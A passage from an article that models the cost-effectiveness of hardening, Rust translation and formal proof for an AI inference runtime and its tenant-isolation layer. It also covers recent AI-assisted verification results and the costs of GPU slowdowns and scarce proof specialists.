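- A flaw in the isolation layer counts 20 times as much as one in the runtime, because it can expose every customer on a machine.
- An engineer costs $300,000 a year.

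| Protection | Cost per line | Flaws removed | Cost for the runtime | Cost for the isolation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler hardening | $2 | 21% | $1 million | $20,000 |
| Translation into safe Rust | $10 | 63% | $5 million | $100,000 |
| Graded proof of Rust code | $100 | 80% | $50 million | $1 million |
| Full proof | $400 | 95% | $200 million | $4 million |

The 21% in the hardening row comes from assuming that 40% of memory errors are spatial, as in Google's record of exploited flaws, and that the checks stop three quarters of those (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.75). Translation removes 90% of memory errors. At Bun's 31 cents a line, model fees would use only $155,000 of the runtime's $5 million, and the rest would pay for about 16 engineer-years of checking and repair.

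The graded-proof price is based on Atmosphere's rate of 340 to 430 verified lines per person-month, or about $65 a line including the code, plus 50% for repairs. The full-proof price excludes later repairs. CHERI isn't in the table because the company can't buy a suitable server.

Dividing flaws removed by cost gives hardening the best score in both layers: 21 flaws per million dollars in the runtime, compared with 12.6 for translation, 1.6 for graded proof and 0.5 for full proof. A layer's size, flaw rate and weight can't change this order, because they affect all four protections equally. But hardening would still leave 79 of the runtime's 100 flaws in place, so it is more useful to ask what each further step adds:

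| Next step | Extra cost | Weighted flaws removed | Per million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden the isolation layer | $20,000 | 8.4 | 420 |
| Translate the isolation layer | $100,000 | 16.8 | 168 |
| Harden the runtime | $1 million | 21 | 21 |
| Translate the runtime | $5 million | 42 | 8.4 |
| Graded proof of the isolation layer | $900,000 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Full proof of the isolation layer | $3 million | 6 | 2.0 |
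| Graded proof of the runtime | $45 million | 17 | 0.4 |
| Full proof of the runtime | $150 million | 15 | 0.1 |

A team that has already decided to translate the isolation layer can skip hardening it. The last steps also assume that work on a graded proof carries over to a full one, which is optimistic.

### When the order changes

Translating the runtime and proving the isolation layer are almost tied. A small change to any of these inputs puts the proof ahead:

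| Input | Starting value | The proof moves ahead when the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a flaw in the isolation layer | 20 | Above 22 |
| Memory errors among the isolation layer's flaws | 70% | Below 65% |
| Cost of translating the runtime | $10 a line | Above $11 |
| Cost of graded proof | $100 a line | Below $91 |

The share of memory errors could well be lower in an isolation layer, where a wrong entry in an ownership table is as serious as a buffer overflow. The market failure affects which weight a provider chooses. A cloud provider that would lose its largest customers after a breach might use 100 instead of 20, and any weight above 56 puts the proof ahead of even hardening the runtime. A provider that expects to pay little for a breach might use 5, and would then leave the proof until much later.

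Translating the runtime would be a better first step than hardening it if translation cost less than $6 a line. That cost is plausible for a parser with good tests, but nobody has shown it for a tensor runtime. A full proof of the runtime would have to cost less than about $18 a line to provide as much assurance per dollar as translation.

### Could AI make proof that cheap?

*PROMISE* (April 2026) described AI-assisted proof as still far from scaling to large proof developments. It cites the example of CertiKOS, a verified operating system with nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of kernel code.

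Later that year, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 OS kernel* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reported a proof of a complete Unix-like teaching kernel. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, runs on several cores, and wasn't designed for verification. With help from Claude Code, the two researchers built their framework and completed the proof in 102 days. The proof covers the compiled kernel, and the work uncovered 11 bugs.

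If both worked on it full time, the labour would cost about $168,000 at the rate above, or $25 a line before model fees. The same allowance for repairs raises that to $38 a line. At that price, proving the isolation layer would remove 24 weighted flaws per million dollars, slightly more than hardening the runtime would.

A company shouldn't budget on $38 yet. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the specifications and abstractions themselves, and their prompts were three times as long as their paper. They didn't prove noninterference, which an isolation layer particularly needs. Their proof has 240 lines for each line of code. At that ratio, a proof of the runtime would have 120 million lines, and a computer would have to recheck the affected parts after every change.

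Other results vary with the size of the task. *SpecAgent* (2026) writes specifications for C programs and tries to verify them, at an average of 62 cents and 28 minutes per benchmark program. It contrasts this with five months of manual work on X509-parser, a library that reads security certificates, but the two figures are for different programs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 43 multi-module programs to write and prove. The best agent completed 27 but proved none of the specifications in the hardest programs. Agents failed most often where a property involved several modules, as tenant isolation does.

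### Slower releases, GPU time and specialists

Labour may not be the largest cost. Stuart Madnick of MIT told Fozi that even modest efficiency gains can save a lot of money in programs that need as much computing as some AI models. If the company spent $100 million a year on GPUs and a translated runtime kept them waiting 1% of the time, it would lose $5 million over five years, as much as the translation itself would cost. A loss of just over 0.1% would be enough for proof of the isolation layer to provide more assurance per dollar than translation.

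The effect is stronger for the CUDA code because that code does the arithmetic. A 1% slowdown would cost the same $5 million, or $100 for each of the 50,000 lines, ten times the assumed price of translation. The company should therefore test the speed of a Rust version of each GPU kernel before adopting it. Checking sizes and positions on the CPU before each kernel launch is a better first step. If this took one engineer two months and removed two of the CUDA code's ten expected flaws, it would remove flaws at a rate of 40 per million dollars.

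Slower releases cost money in a similar way. An improvement that makes the GPUs 2% more productive is worth $2 million a year, so holding it back for three months while engineers repair a proof costs $500,000. Runtime developers look for such improvements all the time. An isolation layer changes less often, and most engine releases don't have to wait for it.

Specialists are also scarce. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) reports that a project collecting almost all open-source systems verified with Verus found only eight, with under 200,000 lines in total. A company needs at least two specialists to maintain a proof, because one may leave. Employing two for five years costs $3 million, more than three times the extra $900,000 in the table. The return on proving the isolation layer then falls from 7.6 to 2.3, unless the same people can also work on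 other components. This is the best reason for a small company to use a component that somebody else has verified.

### Choosing by layer

| Layer | Rate of change | Exposure | Performance limit | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web front end and scheduler | High | Any client can reach them | A slow scheduler keeps the GPU waiting | Authentication, data-only formats, fuzzing |
| Table of cache-block owners | Low once the sharing rules are settled | A mistake can mix up customers' data | A few lookups per block | Rust, a Verus proof of the ownership rules, tenant salts |
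| File parsers and media decoders | Low to moderate | Clients or model suppliers control the input | Mostly CPU time | Rust, or a sandboxed process |
| Tensor runtime | High | Its process holds weights and prompts | Matters when the GPU has to wait | Hardened C++; Rust for parts that handle client data |
| GPU kernels | High | Clients influence lengths and positions | Every 1% adds to the GPU bill | CPU checks; safe Rust for new kernels that match the old speed |
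| GPU driver | Set by the vendor | Programs with GPU access can attack it | Delay at each launch | Prompt updates; separate virtual machines |
| GPU firmware | Low for boot code | A flaw can undermine everything above it | Little, on Nvidia's account of SPARK | Graded proof by the vendor |
| Isolation layer or hypervisor | Low | Every customer on the machine | Small if it stays out of the main data path | Rust and graded proof; full proof if many companies share it |

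The company can act on most of these rows itself. For closed drivers and firmware, it can ask what the vendor has proved and which components the proof covers. The graded standard proposed in Communications of the ACM would make the answers easier to compare.

Sharing a component also spreads the cost of its proof, as with Nvidia's separation kernel. If 100 companies used the same isolation layer, a $4 million proof would cost each of them $40,000, less than two months of one engineer's time.
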